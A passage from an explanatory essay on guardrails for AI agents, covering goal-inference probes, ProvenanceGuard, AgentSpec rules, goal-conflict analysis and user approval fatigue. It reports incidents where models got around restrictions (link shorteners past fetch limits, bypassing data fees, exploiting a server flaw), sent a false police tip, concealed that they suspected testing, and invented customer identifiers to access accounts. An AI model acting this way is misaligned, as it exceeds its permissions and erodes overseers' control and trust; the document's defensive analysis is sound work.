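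A language model's internal activity is available before the agent acts, so reading it could help when there is too little behaviour to infer the agent's goal from. Arghal and colleagues also tried this with probes, small programs trained to predict some fact from a model's internal activity. Their probes located the agent and the goal in a maze with an average error of less than two squares. About 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the map recovered by the probes, so many of its failures probably came from a poor picture of the maze, not a different goal.

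Plans were harder to recover. Just before the agent moved, the best probe predicted its next action correctly in 66% of cases, against 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five actions correctly in at most 7% of cases, which is well above chance but far too low for checking a plan. Changing the activity in a single layer didn't change what the agent did, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent was using the information the probes found.

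Training these probes also required the researchers to know what to look for. They had thousands of mazes with a marked goal square, but nobody has comparable examples of an unsuspected objective.

Two newer methods are less restricted. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for goals inside models as they write programs. For example, a model writing a merge sort has to write code that splits the list and then code that merges the two halves, and each of these subgoals lasts for many words. The paper finds components, which it calls goal heads, that carry information about such goals. It reports that these heads are also informative outside programming, including about the intentions of a misaligned model.

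In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Descriptions become more informative with training because leaving out too much makes the reconstruction worse. The method doesn't require a list of possible objectives beforehand. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable, so they still need to be corroborated by other methods.

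Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This weakens the case for test drives, because an agent that recognises an invented drive may behave differently on a real one.

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes this kind of work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to read their internal activity directly. But even a reliable description of an agent's objective would be a sentence such as "wants to keep storage costs low", and somebody would still have to translate it into a formula, which can introduce errors.

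### Is there one objective to find?

All of this assumes that the agent has an objective, which is disputed. On one view, attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps to explain and predict the system's behaviour, whatever happens inside it. On another, which *Goal Encoding in LLMs* traces to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ned Block, a system has a goal only if it represents that goal internally. Some researchers add that language models learn to imitate human writing, so their behaviour may look purposeful without real intention. The agent in the third row of the reward table would be an example.

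There is evidence that agents' objectives are somewhat stable. The maze agent kept heading for its goal when the maze was rotated, and the goal heads suggest that models represent their goals. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs in which agents had no task. The agents followed patterns that depended on the model they used, rather than exploring at random. The paper attributes these patterns to training on human text.

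The evidence against a single fixed objective is at least as strong. Starace and Soule got the same model to pursue wealth or speed by changing its prompt, and a useless key distracted the maze agent. An LLM agent's prompt also changes after every tool call. It seems more accurate to attribute an objective to a model together with its current prompt than to the model alone. An inferred objective may then be out of date as soon as the agent reads a web page that contains new instructions.

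This matters less for a check before a tool call, because the inferred objective only has to hold for the next few actions. A program can also run the guarantee test on each plausible objective, checking whether it is enough to ensure the user's goal. If the drive holds the only copies of some photos, neither "free 20 GB" nor "keep the drive half empty" guarantees that they survive, so the user needs to protect them whichever objective the agent has.

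## What do checks made just before each action catch?

A guardrail that checks one tool call at a time avoids most of the guesswork about the agent's objective. It uses the user's request, the log so far and the exact call about to run, and it only has to allow or block that call. Two older lines of research also involved checking goals while a system was running.

### Two precursors

Feather, Fickas and colleagues (1998), in *Reconciling System Requirements and Runtime Behavior*, used a monitor to check whether the events recorded so far in a running system break a requirement or an assumption. They tried it on the meeting scheduler, whose designers might assume that participants send in their free dates on time. When a participant doesn't, the monitor reports the obstacle after it has occurred.

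A program could monitor for a boundary condition in the same way. Once the team drive is full (F) and only held files remain (H), whatever happens at the next step will break one of the user's goals. A monitor that checks for the boundary condition "eventually (F and H)" can therefore warn one step ahead, before the agent proposes anything.

*Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) describes a method for an older kind of AI agent, which pursues several goals at once using plans that programmers wrote in advance. For each goal, the method computes which conditions its plans need and which effects they have, separating definite ones from possible ones. The agent then postpones a step if its effects would undo a condition that another goal currently depends on. For example, if one goal involves copying a folder to a temporary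 area to compress it, and another is to empty that area, the agent can achieve both only if the compression finishes first.

This is close to divergence, except that it involves only the agent's goals and not the user's. It also requires a library of plans to summarise, and the summaries can grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans. An LLM agent has no such library because it writes its plans as it goes.

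### How ProvenanceGuard judges a tool call

ProvenanceGuard, the guardrail that She and colleagues built, borrows an idea from databases, where the provenance of a value is the record of where it came from. An agent's context consists of the user's request, the tool documentation, and the earlier calls with their results. A proposed call counts as aligned if its parts can be traced back to this context. It can fail in three ways:

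- **Tool level:** the agent picks the wrong tool, as when it pays Daniel $30 instead of requesting $30 from him.
- **Parameter level:** the tool is right but a value has no basis, such as $300 when the user said $30.
- **Interpretation level:** the request leaves several readings open and the agent picks one. A user says only to "handle" a pending request for money, and the agent pays it, although declining it would fit the instruction equally well.

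Each type has its own predicate. Let t be the tool, d its documentation, a the parameter values, q the user's request, and s a subtask small enough for a single tool call.

ToolProven: there is a subtask s such that SpecifiedBy(t, d) and ContributeTo(s, q) and RelevantTo(d, s)

In words, the documentation describes the tool, completing the subtask would help with the request, and the tool is relevant to the subtask.

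ParamProven: CanAddress(d, a, s), and for every parameter p with value v there is some evidence e such that DerivedFrom(p, v, e)

The call must be able to carry out the subtask with these values. Every value must also follow from the request or earlier results, though it need not appear there word for word. For example, a payment of $1,700 is acceptable if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month.

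InterpProven: no different call satisfies both of the other predicates for the same subtask

If another call is equally well supported, the context doesn't settle what the user wants, and the agent should ask.

The guardrail checks the predicates in three stages and blocks the call at the first failure. Calls that only read information skip these checks, and the guardrail relies on tool developers to mark the tools that change something. In the first stage, a language model judges whether the tool is relevant to the subtask, which is taken from the agent's own plan. In the second, a model decides which parameters should come from the context and looks for evidence for each. Text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt. In the third, a model considers which actions the context would support, without being shown the proposed call, so that it doesn't just find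 reasons to approve it.

### What it caught

She and colleagues tested the guardrail on two sets of traces (records of an agent's tool calls on one task). For the first set, they had GPT-5 attempt tasks from Agent-SafetyBench in which agents tend to act on incomplete information. Two of the researchers labelled the 188 resulting traces by hand and disagreed on eight. They removed six unsuitable cases, which left 148 traces that contained a misaligned action and 34 that did not. The second set came from WorkBench, a collection of simulated office tasks with known correct actions. It had 62 traces in which GPT-4 changed something it shouldn't have, and 326 in which GPT-4 completed all or part of the task correctly.

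They compared the guardrail with a plain prompt that asks a model whether the call is misaligned, and with a single prompt that explains the idea of provenance. Each method ran five times per trace with each of 11 language models. The averages were:

| | Plain prompt | Provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned traces missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned traces missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
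| Interventions on aligned traces, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Interventions on successful traces, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The guardrail is very good at detecting requests that are too vague to act on, which is mostly what the Agent-SafetyBench tasks test. Even weak models missed less than 5% of cases on that set. Much of the gain came from the provenance idea itself, since the single prompt already cut misses by two thirds.

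Interventions on aligned traces rose from 10.9% to 14.5%, an increase that was not statistically significant. But with only 34 such traces, the increase amounts to about one extra trace, and She and colleagues warn against reading much into the result.

ProvenanceGuard's effect on WorkBench varied by model, which the averages hide. GPT-4.1 missed 65% of misaligned traces with the plain prompt and 15% with ProvenanceGuard, and it intervened on successful traces equally often with both. GPT-5 missed 2% and intervened on 45% of successful traces with the plain prompt, compared with 7% and 13% with ProvenanceGuard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also missed more and intervened far less often. For strong models, the guardrail mainly reduced unnecessary interruptions but let a few more mistakes through, which may well be a good trade because users soon tire of false alarms.

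When mistakes are rare, a guardrail that interrupts 13% of good tasks will mostly interrupt tasks that would have gone well. Suppose 2% of an agent's tasks go wrong and the WorkBench averages apply. Out of 1,000 tasks, the guardrail would catch 16 of the 20 bad ones and interrupt about 127 of the 980 good ones, so only one interruption in nine would prevent a mistake. Some of the other interruptions might still be reasonable, because WorkBench counts a task as successful even if the request was vague and the agent guessed correctly.

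The traces averaged just over two steps, and about nine in ten misaligned traces had their first misaligned action by the second step. Goal recognition has almost no evidence at that point, whereas a check on the pending call doesn't need a long history. For this check, ProvenanceGuard made an average of 3.6 model calls per case, which cost about one cent with commercial models and took 2.9 seconds with the fastest one tested.

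### A plan that already contains the mistake

ToolProven requires the subtask to contribute to the user's request, but the first stage, as She and colleagues describe it, checks only whether the tool is relevant to the subtask. It assumes the subtask contributes because it comes from the agent's plan.

She and colleagues explain that the payment to Daniel fails because the subtask "transfer money" doesn't contribute to a request for money. But the payment could pass if the agent's plan contained that subtask. The call would pass the first stage because the payment tool is relevant to the subtask, and the second because the name and amount both come from the user's request. In the third stage, a model that hasn't seen the call may correctly conclude that the context supports only one action, requesting $30. The paper describes blocking the call when the context supports more than one action,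 but it doesn't describe comparing a single supported action with the proposed call. Adding that comparison would be simple and would probably catch this case.

She and colleagues acknowledge that a plan that justifies a call can itself be misaligned. They considered having the guardrail work out its own subtasks, but this would take longer and the resulting plan could also be wrong.

Their experiments also make the plan look more reliable than it may be in practice. Neither benchmark records what the agent planned, so GPT-5 reconstructed each subtask afterwards from the context and the proposed call. A model shown a payment to Daniel will probably write "pay Daniel", and the first stage then checks whether a payment tool is suitable for paying somebody. Plans reconstructed this way make calls easier to approve, which may have increased misses on WorkBench and reduced interventions. A test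 with plans that agents wrote before acting would show how much this affects the results.

The third predicate also depends on the subtask. If the subtask is "handle the request", paying and declining are both possible, so the call fails the check. If it is "pay the request", declining doesn't address the subtask, so the payment passes under the literal definition. The low miss rate on vague requests suggests that the language models applied the predicate more sensibly than if they had followed the definition literally.

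### Formal predicates, informal judgments

A program can look up whether the documentation describes a tool. The guardrail relies on the agent's plan to determine whether the subtask contributes to the request, and a language model judges the other three relations, such as whether a value follows from the evidence. The predicates therefore don't provide the kind of guarantee a solver gives, and two runs on the same call can give different results. But they specify what the model judges and in what order, and a reviewer can look at the evidence the model found for each value. The guardrail also doesn't translate the whole request into logic, so it avoids the errors that translation introduces.

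InterpProven is the hardest predicate to establish because it holds only if no other suitable call exists. A model that misses an alternative will approve the call.

### Traceable calls that still do harm

On the team drive, the interpretation check might save the photos, even though nobody mentioned them. "Free up space" could mean deleting photos, installers or exports, so the guardrail should block the deletion and ask for clarification. It should also block deleting a worthless installer, because it detects that the request is vague but has no information about which files matter.

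The framework can miss a conflict between the user's own goals. When the drive is full of files under legal hold, deleting one serves the user's storage rule but breaks the legal-hold rule. The call can be traced to the storage rule, and the file's name comes from a listing the agent has just read. None of the predicates requires a call to be compatible with everything the user said. A language model that reads the whole request may still detect the conflict, but that would depend on the model rather than the framework.

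Provenance also doesn't establish that the evidence is true. If a held file has lost its tag, the agent can trace its deletion to an instruction to delete every old untagged file. A false account number that the agent read on a web page also has a source in its history. She and colleagues limit their work to settings without an attacker and leave hostile instructions to other defences.

The guardrail can't detect a mismatch when the call matches its context. The other gap is goals that fail when an agent does nothing. For example, an agent that ignores a full drive breaks a storage rule without proposing a call, so there is no call to check.

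### Rules written in advance

A different kind of guardrail applies fixed rules, whatever the request was. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give users a small language for such rules. Each has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning their son, but the user may also know other people called Bob. The rule is:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to make a transfer.
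- **Check:** the recipient is not a verified family member.
- **Enforce:** ask the user to confirm.

The other possible responses are to stop the action, have the language model re-examine it, or carry out a predefined action instead. A rule can also run when the situation changes or when the agent finishes. A check when the agent finishes can catch some omissions, for example by testing whether the drive is still full.

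Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and all the hazardous actions in their tests with household robots, and added only milliseconds of delay. Such rules are much faster than ProvenanceGuard because the program evaluates a condition instead of querying a model several times. The results depend on who writes the rules. When OpenAI's o1 wrote them, the rules identified 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robots' hazards, and kept self-driving cars within the law in five of eight scenarios.

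The legal-hold rule for the team drive is easy to write. Before any deletion, it checks whether the file is on the legal department's list and, if so, blocks the deletion. This enforces an Avoid goal even if the agent's goal is to delete the file. Checking the list instead of the tag also handles the missing-tag obstacle, but only because somebody anticipated it.

Two sound rules can still conflict. Suppose another rule responds to a full drive by deleting the largest old file. Once only held files remain, the first rule must block the second rule's deletions. If it does, the held files are safe, but the drive stays full and uploads fail. Both rules have worked as written, and unless one of them includes a message to the user, nobody learns that the two goals conflict.

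This clash would be easier to find in advance than one in an ordinary request, because the rules already have the form "if this, then that". A program could replace each trigger and condition with a letter and search for boundary conditions before the agent starts. Somebody would still have to supply the domain properties, because "is a family member" and "is on the payroll" are just two letters to a solver, and the rules don't state whether one person can be both.

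### What each check detects

Other guardrails differ in what they compare the action with. According to She and colleagues, InferAct (2025) asks a language model whether the agent is "progressing correctly" towards the user's task, but doesn't define progress. GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, also from 2025, check actions against safety rules and policies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes the company's own classifier, which looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

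| Check | What it compares | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| The 1998 requirements monitor | Recorded events with requirements and assumptions | An obstacle that has occurred |
| The 2003 interference check | The effects of one plan with the needs of another | A clash among the agent's own goals, similar to a divergence |
| ProvenanceGuard | A tool call with its context | A mismatch, or a request that is too vague |
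| InferAct | The agent's actions with the user's task | A mismatch, loosely defined |
| AgentSpec | An action or event with a written rule | A broken rule, or an obstacle that the rule's author foresaw |
| GuardAgent and ShieldAgent | Actions with a safety policy | A broken rule |
| Anthropic's classifier | An action with known kinds of misbehaviour | A suspicious action, whatever the goal |

None of the checks on LLM agents tests for a divergence. Several would stop an action caused by one, but they would report it as a bad action by the agent. The user might not realise that their own instructions had made some failure unavoidable.

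### When a task meets a restriction

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude models acted on real websites and systems in ways nobody intended. The cases fall into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee requirement for accessing data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

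Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, according to a Korean summary of the report, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). When a model couldn't finish a task as instructed, it went around the restriction instead of stopping. The cases of restricted data fit the Achieve-Avoid pattern from 1998 closely:

- always, if the agent has a task that needs certain data then eventually it obtains them (goal)
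- always, if the data are closed to the agent then from that moment on it never accesses them (goal)
- always, if the agent obtains the data then it accesses them (domain property)

The pattern's boundary condition is then that the agent eventually has a task that needs the data while they are closed to it. An analyst could have written this down before the first run, without knowing which website would be involved. The limits on the fetching tool fit the same pattern if "closed" means that the tool is not allowed to open the page. Anthropic has not given enough detail about the software flaws to tell whether they fit too.

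The goals conflict only if the task is taken literally. Most principals would be satisfied if the agent reported that it couldn't get the data, and if the first goal allowed this, the agent could meet both goals. Divergence analysis would have helped here by showing that the instructions leave out this alternative.

The analysis would not have predicted which goal the model would abandon. A boundary condition shows only that at least one goal must fail, so the analysis would also have fitted a model that stopped and left its task unfinished. Inferring the agent's objective might not have helped much either. In a September 2026 assessment of earlier and more serious incidents, Anthropic found that the models had never deviated from trying to solve the exercises they were given. An observer who inferred their objective from their actions could therefore have correctly concluded that they were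 pursuing the assigned task, yet missed the conflict, which was over what they were prepared to do to complete it.

ProvenanceGuard would probably have missed the restricted data as well, because it doesn't check calls that only read information, such as fetching a page. A rule that blocks certain addresses would have checked the call, but it relies on the domain property that the address in the call is the address of the page the agent reaches. A shortened link makes that property false because its address differs from that of the page it leads to. An analyst could have found this obstacle by regression from the goal "the agent never opens a blocked page".

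The form submission was a different kind of failure. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates it to 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form, which the model used to send an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

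No two stated goals clashed here, because the model could have performed an example task on that page, such as finding the date of the crime, without breaking any instruction. The instructions left out the goal that nobody outside the test should receive false information. The guarantee test fails for this goal, because the model could follow every instruction, at least on a narrow reading of "destructive", and still send the tip. Obstacle analysis quickly leads to the dangerous circumstance, a randomly chosen page with a form whose submissions real people read and act on, but only after somebody states the goal, and the person who wrote the instructions had evidently not thought of it.

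ProvenanceGuard would also have had trouble blocking this call. The model wrote that it recalled seeing somebody who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The guardrail exempts the free text of messages, so it would not have checked this unsourced claim. The interpretation stage might have blocked the call, because "perform an example task" could mean so many different actions. But it would have blocked almost everything else the model tried to submit or change in that evaluation for the same reason.

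A fixed rule could have stopped the tip. A rule against submitting police forms would have required foresight that was missing when the instructions were written. A broader rule, that the agent must ask before sending anything to an outside website, requires only that somebody recognise that a message to a stranger can do harm.

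## What should happen after a conflict is flagged?

A rule that makes the agent ask before acting delays a doubtful action, but someone still has to decide what the agent should do instead. The user can revise the goals if the warning comes before the agent starts. If it comes when a tool call is about to run, there is usually only time to ask the user or block the call.

### Ways to resolve a conflict

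Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe many ways to resolve an obstacle and base the choice on an analysis of the obstacle's likelihood, its severity and the costs. Most of these ways also suit a divergence, which van Lamsweerde and colleagues resolved by adding goals or rewriting existing ones. The last column shows how they would apply to a team drive full of files under legal hold.

| Strategy | Example from the 2000 paper | On the team drive |
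|---|---|---|
| Choose other subgoals | Ask participants for their free dates instead of reading calendars they neglect | Archive files instead of deleting them |
| Reassign the goal | A secretary supplies a busy participant's dates | An administrator deals with a full drive |
| Prevent the obstacle | Reminders stop people forgetting a meeting | Buy storage before held files fill the drive |
| Weaken the goal | Expect only people who heard about the meeting early enough | Require deletions only while other files remain |
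| Change the domain | Videoconferencing makes an inconvenient location harmless | Give held files a drive of their own |
| Reduce the obstacle | Libraries fine late borrowers | Remind lawyers to release files from closed cases |
| Restore the goal | Send a lost paper to the reviewer again | Free the space as soon as a hold ends |
| Mitigate the effects | Participants who can't come send an apology | Warn the team that uploads will fail |
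| Do nothing | Accept obstacles with minor consequences | Live with a full drive for a day |

Trying to prevent an obstacle can also reveal that it could never occur. An analyst who proposes the goal "held files never fill the drive" may learn that the legal department always moves those files elsewhere before the drive fills. The analyst then records the statement as a domain property, which removes the conflict without changing the existing goals.

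### Weakening the storage goal

To weaken a goal, the analyst first rewrites it so that it no longer fails in the problem case, for example by adding a condition after the "if". The analyst then carries the change through the goal graph, because the weaker goal may no longer be enough to satisfy its parent goal.

With F for a full drive, H for a drive where only held files remain and D for a deletion, the weakened storage goal and the unchanged legal-hold goal are:

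- always, if F and not H then next D
- always, if H then next not D

The original goals conflicted whenever F and H were both true. Now only the legal-hold rule applies at such a step, so the agent can meet both goals by leaving the files alone. The two rules can't both apply at the same step, because one requires H to be true and the other requires it to be false.

The second step shows what was lost in the repair. The storage goal presumably served the larger goal that the team can always upload files, but it no longer guarantees this. The user can accept the gap or add a goal to cover it, such as "always, if F and H then next N", where N means that the agent notifies the team. The added goal doesn't require deletion, so it doesn't bring the clash back.

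The recheck should also include the more accurate legal-hold rule, under which the agent never deletes any file that is on hold. This time a clash remains. Suppose the drive is full at step 3 and a single file is not on hold, so the storage goal requires a deletion at step 4. If a new court case puts that file on hold in between, any deletion at step 4 breaks the legal-hold rule. The boundary condition is "eventually (F and not H, and next H)". Checking for held files at the moment of the deletion removes it:

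always, if F then next (D or H)

In words, one step after the drive is full, either the agent deletes a file or only held files remain.

### Searching for a repair automatically

Carvalho and colleagues automated this kind of rewriting in ACoRe (2023). Their program takes the goals, the domain properties and the boundary conditions that an earlier search found. It makes small changes to the goals or combines parts of different candidates, and it scores each result on four measures:

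- whether the new goals are consistent with each other and with the domain properties
- for how many of the boundary conditions the new goals can now all hold
- how little the text has changed
- how many behaviours satisfy both the old and the new goals, as a share of those that satisfy either

The repair method was tested on 25 specifications, each with at most 11 goals and domain properties combined. Each search ran ten times and tried up to 1,000 candidates. Both genetic algorithms found at least one repair for every specification. Depending on the specification and the algorithm, a run produced an average of one to eight repairs that no other candidate beat overall, few enough for an engineer to read. But a search that made random changes without using scores also found repairs for all but one specification, so finding at least one repair is fairly easy.

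Finding the repair an engineer would choose is harder. For eight of the specifications, the literature contained a version that engineers had corrected by hand. The genetic algorithms found repairs equivalent to or more general than three of these, including one for the mine pump. Engineers had proposed two repairs for the pump. One runs it for high water only when there is no methane, which accepts the risk of a flood. The other stops it for methane only when the water isn't high, which accepts the risk of an explosion.

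ACoRe's scores can't settle such a choice. On the team drive, ACoRe could add "and not H" to the storage goal or "and not F" to the legal-hold goal. Both edits change the text by the same amount and, because the two goals mirror each other, preserve the same number of behaviours. They would get identical scores, even though the second lets the agent delete held files whenever the drive is full. To rule out the second edit, the user would have to mark the legal-hold goal as one ACoRe must not change.

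The test for a successful repair is also lenient, because it needs only one behaviour in which the boundary condition and all the new goals are true. For example, the program could change the storage goal to "always, if F then next next D", which delays the deletion by a step. This counts as a repair because the agent can meet both goals if the hold ends in the meantime. But the hold is far more likely to continue, in which case the goals conflict one step later. Searching for boundary conditions again after every repair would catch this.

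### Asking what the user wants

Only the user can say which goal should give way, and language models are not yet good at finding out. When Sikes and Sreedharan told models to infer a user's real goals, the models asked no questions unprompted, though the prompt requested an answer, which may have discouraged questions. The experiment used 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains. In each problem, the user had two to six goals, and the model knew only some of them.

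In a second experiment, three of the models were told to ask questions first. Another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, played the human. The table shows how often two of the models named exactly the right goals, with the final request worded the same way.

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
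| Serving snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking helped a lot in the blocks domain but made Qwen worse in the other four. The share of answers that added goals the user didn't have rose after asking, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

These results are surprisingly poor given that the simulated human often listed every goal outright. It also sometimes made false statements, which may explain some of the errors. A real user would differ in both respects, so the experiment is better evidence of how well mid-sized models use an answer than of how well questions would work with people.

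### When to ask, and how often

The timing of clarification also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a fixed point while the agent worked. On one set of tool-use tasks, when an unclear goal was never clarified, at least one of three attempts succeeded in 40% of cases. The figure was 78% when the clarification came a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, by which point the agent had done too much work towards the wrong goal.

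In code-repair tasks, by contrast, agents that learned a missing rule nine tenths of the way through still succeeded more often, 68% of the time instead of 56%, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. Restoring a deleted file is harder, so a late reminder about legal holds would help much less.

Without being told to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the models did ask, the first question came about halfway through the session on average. If a solver finds a conflict in the request itself, the agent can ask about it earlier, before the first tool call.

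Each question also takes some of the user's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measured this burden on customer-service tasks with eight models and simulated users. Each question adds one point to a conversation's burden score, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is unnecessary. When human annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions, they found the one with the higher score more tiring in 75% of their clear judgments.

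A limit of one question per task cut the cost by 73%, but the agents kept only 49% of the gain in task score that they got from unlimited questions. A limit of three cut the cost by 36% and kept 80% of the gain. Just telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the cost by 16%. Some models gained much more from asking than others. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

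Zhang and colleagues consider a question valuable if the task depends on the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. A question about a boundary condition can easily meet this standard. For the drive, the agent might ask, "If the drive is full and everything left is on legal hold, should I leave it full and tell you?" The agent can look up which files are on hold, but not which of its two instructions the user would give up.

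### Users who approve everything

A user can answer a request for approval without reading it, but not a question like this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. That gap is very large, even considering that the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own files, and that Anthropic was making the case for its automatic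 check.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. It attributes 80 of these to users switching on automatic approval, and 31 to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files (some reports involved both). On the team drive, "this deletes three files that have no other copy" would be a better prompt than the bare command.

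Users can also postpone a decision by writing a rule that tells the agent to ask. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 114 of the participants' 140 rules did this, and only 26 settled anything in advance. Agents working under these rules carried out 148 actions that went too far, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. A flat ban on sharing private data would have stopped all the actions that overshared it without blocking anything the tasks required. These results favour rewriting the goal to settle a foreseeable clash over adding "ask me first" to it.

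### More false alarms than true ones

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes Anthropic's own figures for its automatic check, which flags 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake and misses 17% of actions in which the agent really goes too far. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 10 of them harmful:

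| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful calls | 8 | 2 |
| 9,990 harmless calls | 40 | 9,950 |

When the agent makes 10 harmful calls, five of every six alarms are false. If it made 100, the same check would raise about 83 true alarms and 40 false ones, so about a third would be false. An alarm is therefore less likely to be true when the agent makes fewer harmful calls.

The value of the eight true alarms depends on the response. If the program blocks every flagged call, it prevents eight harmful actions and interrupts 40 harmless ones. If it instead refers flagged calls to users who reject only 13.6% of dangerous commands, it prevents about one harmful action. That estimate is probably too low, because someone who sees only 48 requests in 10,000 calls can give each one more attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect and finds that a guard that consults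 a person more often can produce a worse outcome, because the reviewer tires. The paper did not test this by observing people.

### What happens after a block

Blocking an action doesn't depend on a tired user, but the agent still has to get the task done. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested blocking in 2,970 runs of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, using two small open-weight models. In one setup, a second copy of the model checked each action against the company's rules. It blocked forbidden actions and gave the agent a reason, and the agent could try again up to three times.

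For GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, this verifier stopped 94.1% of the actions that it should have stopped. Yet across both models and domains, at most 4.7% of tasks ended both correctly and without a violation. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding in their field, and explain it by agents that look for other unsafe routes after a block. The runs without a verifier suggest a different reading:

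| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Safely completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Safely completed, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe completion was just as low without blocking, so blocking did not cause it. These models failed most tasks anyway, and when they succeeded, they had usually broken a rule, often by inventing an identifier. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give any details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account.

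The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the table. Nearly every task that GPT-OSS-20B completed in the shop contained a violation even with the verifier, so the figure probably leaves out many of the invented identifiers. The study does establish that the verifier increased safe completion very little while using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence Very Low because nobody has replicated it, and stronger models may recover better from a block.

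A block works better if the agent has a permitted action to take next. In one airline run, the verifier rejected a booking change and returned a message that the agent first had to check the customer's identity. The agent asked for the details and completed the task safely. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones and so raises the agent's success rate. They want future systems to replan whole stretches of a task this way.

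Without such an alternative, the agent may find its own. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automatic check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. If a team drive is full of held files and a guardrail only refuses deletions, the agent still has its original storage goal and may next try to move the files elsewhere. If the user has already weakened that goal and added the notification, the guardrail can direct the agent to notify the team and stop, which completes the task as the user now defines it.
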